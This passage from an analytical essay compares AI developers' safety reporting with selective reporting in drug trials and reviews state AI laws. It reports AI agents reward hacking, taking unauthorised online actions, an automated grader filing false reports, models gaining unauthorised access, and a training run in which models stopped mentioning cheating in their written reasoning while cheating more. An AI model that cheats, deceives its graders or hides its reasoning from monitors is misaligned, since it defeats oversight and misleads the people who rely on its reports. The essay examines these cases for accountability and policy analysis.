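Reporting on agents is also patchy. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 widely used agents. Of these, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published outside testing. Some of these products run on another company's model, whose system card may cover part of the risk. But an agent can behave differently from the underlying model because its maker adds tools, instructions and access to users' accounts.

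Researchers have also begun to write reporting standards for AI tests, similar to the CONSORT checklist for drug trials. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under STREAM, developers would explain what a test measures, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how people score on the same questions. Readers need the human scores to tell whether a model's score of 60% is alarming or trivial.

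### Choosing among results

A developer can also publish accurate results selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. The study covered about two million of these comparisons and 243 models.

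A few developers could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they did not want published. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

If all 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above the true level. A developer that publishes only that score will exaggerate the model's quality without fabricating any data. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, their scores differed by 17 points.

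Versions of a model usually differ in quality, so testing several and releasing the best can be sensible. The practice becomes misleading when the developer advertises the score of a version that users cannot get. In April 2025 Meta announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The announcement described the tested model as an experimental chat version. The publicly released version later ranked about 32nd.

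Google and OpenAI had also received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of a model without Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a related test, the first copy had a win rate of 23.5% and the second 49.9%.

The site's operators replied that they tried to honour every developer's requests for tests, so it was not unfair for a company that asked for more tests to get them. They said they had announced their policy on private testing in March 2024. They also objected that the 112% figure came from a different benchmark, in which an AI model replaces human voters as the judge. This is a fair objection to applying the figure to Chatbot Arena scores, but it does not address the concern about withdrawn results. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with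 the companies they criticised.

The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but the case shows that outside testing does not prevent selective reporting if developers can choose which results appear.

### Outside tests of the same models

Outsiders can check a developer's result most directly by repeating the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

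Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have tested with more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested earlier. Both figures could therefore be correct, but a customer who relied on OpenAI's would have expected too much from the released model.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic ran its tests of misaligned behaviour on four OpenAI models. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more of those questions but made more mistakes.

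In the exchange, both companies reported some results that favoured the competitor, whereas in the trials of rival antipsychotics the sponsor's drug nearly always won. But the companies had agreed in advance to take part and used their own tests, some of which they had developed on their own models. They had also switched off some safeguards that ordinary users would meet. The results do not show whether either company's earlier system cards had been too favourable, because neither company set out to repeat the tests in the other's cards.

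Government institutes have tested models too. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but an American government body has a political interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

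The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it had tested. It did not name the models behind most of its results, so readers could not compare those results with the developers' own claims.

The institute also found problems it had not set out to measure. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. The incidents show that agents can behave this way, but a few cases in one set of tests cannot show how common it is.

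The security company Gray Swan has published results for many named models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent uses a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method: each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. These are the results for seven of the 20 models:

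| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A different set of 25 scenarios could easily reverse the order of the top two models, but it is unlikely to remove the gap between the top and bottom models. The three Google models differ greatly from each other, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about a company's other models.

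Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores harder to inflate but also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The company sells AI security products, and AI developers have sponsored some of its competitions, so it has a stake in the results. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about "settings where the stakes are higher". That is plausible, but the benchmark tests only ordinary tasks.

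None of this work is equivalent to the Cochrane review of drug funding. Reuel and colleagues compared how thoroughly developers and outsiders covered each topic, not whether developers got better results. Gray Swan tested many models the same way but did not compare its figures with those in system cards. A proper comparison would match developers' scores with outsiders' scores on the same test for a large sample of models. Both would have to use the same version of each model, the same safeguards and similar computing power, because the o3 case shows how much a result can shift when these differ.

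### Incidents that developers disclosed late or published themselves

In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a little-used German software wiki. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) writes that the company seems to have known about it for many months.

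The wiki episode is a documented case of a developer not disclosing a known incident, but it is much weaker evidence of concealment than the Vioxx documents. While patients were still taking Vioxx, Merck had an internal analysis showing a threefold risk of death. The wiki episode involved unauthorised behaviour on someone else's website, and Moody relies on an outside reconstruction, not internal memos showing what staff knew and why they kept quiet. OpenAI said that the industry lacked rules for reporting such events and that it was "past time for us to define standards" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). The lack of a standard explains why nobody was sure what to report, but OpenAI could still have reported the incident.

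Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published reports of six safety incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced an internal process for staff to raise safety problems.

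Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October the total had reached 19 incidents in which AI models had failed to follow instructions or had done things nobody had authorised. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. The four added in October all dated from June, but OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September, so at least part of the delay in disclosing those three came from not noticing them.

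The number 19 is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give a rate, such as incidents per million runs. The company also decides what counts as an incident and how serious it is. It has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and to all training that uses rewards, which should reveal more incidents even if the models behave no worse, just as drug trials record more side effects when they ask every patient about them. A developer that publishes no incidents may have safer models or may not be looking for incidents.

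AI models do some of the checking, and they can fail. In one of the October cases, an automated grader did not consistently flag an agent's unauthorised behaviour. In a separate incident on 6 October, a grader tried to submit false reports about its findings.

Outside scrutiny can help a company find incidents that its own search missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth case.

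The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but Claude is one of Anthropic's own models, and the first scan looked only for signs of internet access.

Google published an unfavourable finding about its training methods. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

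*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%, so anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating less. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the run began with 1,000 cases of cheating and that number also grew by 26%, unmentioned cases would have risen from 112 to about 459.

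In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. But the affected run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ in a full-scale run.

Cheng also points out that even honest reporting could not have disclosed that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

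## Whether the drug evidence applies to AI developers

Nobody has compared developers' safety results with outsiders' results across a large sample of models. Much of the case for doubting those results therefore rests on an analogy with drug trials:

1. Drug companies that controlled the design, counting and publication of their trials reported results that favoured their products.
2. AI developers control the same steps when they test their own models.
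3. Developers' published safety results therefore probably make their models look safer than they are.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is well supported for benefits. But a test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon measures harm, and the Cochrane review's estimate for harms was compatible with bias in either direction. There is stronger evidence that published articles left out many harms. The analogy therefore gives more reason to expect gaps in system cards than to expect developers to report better results than outsiders on the same safety test. The evidence on benefits applies more closely to the coding and mathematics scores that developers advertise.

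The second premise is mostly true, and in some ways developers have more control than drug companies. A drug company needs an ethics committee to approve its protocol and a regulator to approve its product, while a developer usually needs neither. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a developer can also influence what outside testers test, when they test it and what they publish. Developers and testers usually negotiate their contracts case by case, and the public rarely sees the terms.

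The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that AI developers gain from favourable safety results, as drug companies do. The second is that outsiders are no better at catching selective reporting by AI developers than by drug companies.

### The same choices at each step

An AI developer can choose an easy test, much as a drug company can choose a weak comparator, such as a rival drug at too low a dose. A model may pass a test that checks only whether it refuses blunt requests for help with a crime, yet comply when someone disguises the request. One easy test matters less than one weak comparator, because developers usually run dozens of tests while a trial has only one or two comparators. But a developer can also choose which test results to emphasise, as the Study 329 article did with outcomes.

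A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities, like a drug company asking patients about side effects, will find less if it searches half-heartedly. A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 weapons-related tasks on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about five. With ten independent attempts per task, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so it will solve about 40. If the developer treats a score of 20 as dangerous, only the ten-attempt test will identify the model as dangerous. Both scores are accurate, but the one-attempt score understates what a determined criminal could get from the model by trying repeatedly.

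Danger thresholds serve roughly the same purpose as significance thresholds, but AI developers have more freedom to set them than drug companies, which mostly have to accept the 5% convention. SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but its main section, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not set a level. A developer that materially changes its published safety plan must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

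Readers may take "below the threshold" to mean "safe", just as they may take "no significant difference" to mean "no harm". By the rule of three, a model that does nothing harmful in 3,000 test runs could still do so as often as once in a thousand runs. Developers, unlike drug companies, can repeat a test cheaply, but no number of repetitions will show how the model behaves in situations that nobody thought to test.

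An AI model's release date can work like the data cut-off in a drug trial. The VIGOR article on Vioxx used an earlier cut-off for heart attacks than for stomach problems. A system card published on release day leaves out whatever testers would have found a week later. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies for safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. A release date is at least public, and a developer can correct its system card afterwards. But the release immediately exposes users to any problems the testers missed, whereas a company that finishes a trial of a new drug still has to wait for a regulator to approve it.

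### Differences that weaken the analogy

Outsiders can often check a released model's score by rerunning the test through the developer's ordinary paid service, whereas repeating a large drug trial takes patients, doctors, millions of dollars and often years. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 in the same month the model came out. Developers know this can happen, which gives them a reason to be careful with scores that others can check.

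Having outsiders repeat a developer's tests works less well for the most dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use some systems only internally or offer versions with fewer safeguards only to certain customers. Safeguards on the public version can also hide what the underlying model can do. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, since publishing them could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests exactly.

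AI developers sometimes gain from stressing a model's power, whereas a drug company seldom gains from reporting a side effect. A model that is good at finding security holes is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the same skill attracts customers and investors. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities can also oblige the developer to add safeguards or restrict sales. Developers' tests could therefore either overstate or understate these abilities. The analogy with drugs is stronger for tests of whether safeguards work or whether a model follows instructions, because hardly any customer wants a model that fails them and the developer's incentive is therefore clearer.

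Finally, AI has no settled measure of harm. The omission of three heart attacks from the VIGOR article was easy to describe because doctors broadly agree on what a heart attack is. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories that each require certain safeguards. Without an agreed measure, it is harder to accuse a developer of reporting the wrong number, but developers are also free to choose a flattering measure. In Study 329, much of the suicidal behaviour was not reported as such because the company could choose what to call it.

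### Differences that strengthen it

The APPROVe trial revealed the danger of Vioxx by comparing it with a placebo, but there is no placebo group for a model already in use. If someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack, nobody can observe what that person would have done without it. Researchers can give the model to half of a group of volunteers and compare how well both halves do on a harmless version of the task. That measures how much the model helps, but not how much damage it causes in the world.

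US drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, including data files that reviewers can reanalyse. FDA staff noticed the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx from data that Merck had sent them. None of the three state laws on advanced AI requires developers to send regulators the raw records of their tests.

Lawsuits have revealed much of what companies did not publish about their drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that patients' lawsuits can lead to discovery, the process that forces a company to hand over documents. Researchers have nothing like the Merck documents for AI developers' safety tests, and the newest AI laws may not lead to any. New York's and Illinois's laws do not let private citizens sue over violations, although people harmed by a model can still sue under other laws.

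Models also change after testing. The AI Now Institute contrasts AI systems with a drug, which is "a fixed object". The Vioxx that Merck withdrew in 2004 was the same compound it had tested in the 1990s. A developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A system card that was accurate when published can therefore describe a version of the system that customers no longer use.

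Many of the people AI harms are not its users. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, such as an employer that buys it, from its subjects, such as the job applicants it screens. A rejected applicant may not know that an AI system was involved, and a hospital's patients may not know that hackers used a model to help attack it. A patient who feels ill after taking a pill can tell a doctor, stop taking it and perhaps sue, but people harmed by an AI system they don't use can rarely report the harm or switch to another product, so the developer has less to fear from them.

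When a developer publishes a score for a model that anyone can use, outsiders can make up for some of these problems by testing the model themselves. This helps little with unreleased models or with results that the developer never mentioned.

### Proposals modelled on drug regulation

The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, brought together experts on drugs and AI to discuss whether AI needs an equivalent of the FDA. Its report takes no side, but it treats "an FDA for AI" as too blunt a comparison and examines which of the agency's powers would be useful. Approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Companies have the strongest reason to cooperate while the agency can still keep them out of the market, and the FDA's influence falls sharply once a product is on sale.

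The report concludes that this approach suits particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with such a model. The FDA already regulates some applications. By May 2024 it had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024).

The AI Now Institute also emphasises that regulation produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. For example, the FDA's heart-risk rule for diabetes drugs led to the discovery of saxagliptin's risk of heart failure.

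Others want the models themselves to require approval. *Certified Safe* calls for "earnest consideration" of an approval system for frontier AI (the most advanced models). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had already examined how FDA-style oversight could apply to general-purpose models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems and would require independent audits. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also wants an FDA-style approval system.

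Opponents think approval would be slow and possibly unlawful. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, called it a "recipe for technological stagnation". Responding to a report that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models, the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that waiting for the FDA had held back promising medicines and that approval would do the same to AI. By late July the government was said to be close to a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about whether it would really be voluntary.

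Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring prior approval for AI models could violate the US Constitution because models generate speech. It also questions what "proven safe" would mean for a model, and recommends voluntary testing and shared standards instead of prior approval. The safety question is serious because a regulator cannot weigh risks against benefits without an agreed way to measure both.

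These objections are mainly to a veto over new models. The drug evidence supports access to records more strongly than it supports a veto. FDA approval did not stop misleading articles about Vioxx or paroxetine, and outsiders found the problems only after they obtained fuller data. A government could require developers to keep test records and hand them over, even if it had no power to block a release. The AI Now Institute thinks that FDA-style documentation alone would be a very large improvement. Developers would probably still object that sharing the records put their trade secrets at risk.

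Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by private organisations with secure access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second, at which auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

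Some of the people behind this proposal work for organisations that test models or might sell audits, so they could benefit from it. But they cite some evidence that outside checks work. Government institutes in Britain and the US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further and proposes putting independent examiners inside the companies, an approach modelled on bank and nuclear supervision. US agencies would first have six months to publish a common scale of hazards.

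### Three state laws and their drug counterparts

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of SB 315's main duties start a year later. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares those duties with the closest rules for drugs.

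| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois | Nearest drug rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Registering a trial's planned outcomes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments at release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Posting trial results |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Urgent reports of serious, unexpected reactions |
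| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 | JAMA's former rule on outside statisticians |
| Give regulators the raw test records | No | No | No | Sending data files to the FDA |

The rules for AI developers are looser than those for drug trials. A trial's registry entry lists the outcomes the researchers will measure, so a reader can check whether an article reports them. An AI safety plan must describe the developer's approach but need not list its tests. A drug company that posts trial results must list every serious adverse event by treatment group, while an AI developer can publish a summary in a system card and redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or security.

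AI developers also have to report a narrower range of incidents than drug companies do. A drug company may have to send an urgent report after a single unexpected hospital admission. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the Californian law. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way. The 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents made on a German wiki would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident.

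An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first to require independent audits of frontier models. Under the law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

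New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. The EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York announced a dedicated enforcement team in November. Enforcement may matter more than the size of the fines, since the FDA has hardly used its power to fine companies for failing to report trial results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will also make large developers pay the running costs of the office that oversees them. The AI Now Institute criticises a similar arrangement at the FDA because it can give companies influence over their regulator.

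### Whether these laws would catch a Vioxx-type omission

Many omissions would fall outside the three laws. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Vioxx harmed people one at a time, as would a chatbot that slightly raised the risk of suicide among millions of users. A developer that left that risk out of its system card would probably not break the laws.

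The missing result could instead concern a catastrophic risk. Two weeks before release, a developer's staff might find three cases in which a model gave real help with a biological weapon. The developer leaves them out of the system card because they came after an internal cut-off, the same reason Merck gave for omitting the three heart attacks. All three states require the card to summarise the results and prohibit the developer from making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a cut-off date set in advance might support that defence. Officials in California and New York would also need someone to tell them about the omitted cases, because they do not routinely see the test records.

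An Illinois auditor would have a better chance of finding the three cases. The official text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which also covers the published summaries and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor who compared the system card with the test records could find the omission. But the audit is annual, so people might already have been using the model for months by then. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Because of similar restrictions, the team reanalysing Study 329 could read the forms of only a third of the patients.

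Selective reporting like Merck's in the Alzheimer's trials would be harder to catch. Merck had an internal analysis showing three times the risk of death, but sent the FDA a count that made the difference look smaller. Developers must send all three states regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer could choose a favourable method for these assessments, and officials would not have the data to recalculate the result. An Illinois auditor might find the less favourable analysis, but only by knowing to ask for it or by searching widely. An employee could also reveal it, and the Illinois law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

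A developer could leave out a test without being caught under any of the laws. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own plan, not whether the plan was good enough. An auditor who checked every record of the hypothetical gout trial that stopped after six months would also have found nothing wrong.

Independent researchers will see less than the auditor. In Illinois, developers must publish the audit report but can redact it, and the state's freedom of information law will not cover the full version or the auditor's working papers. New York's incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. A researcher who wanted to examine an AI model the way Psaty and Kronmal examined Vioxx would still need a lawsuit, a leak or the developer's permission.
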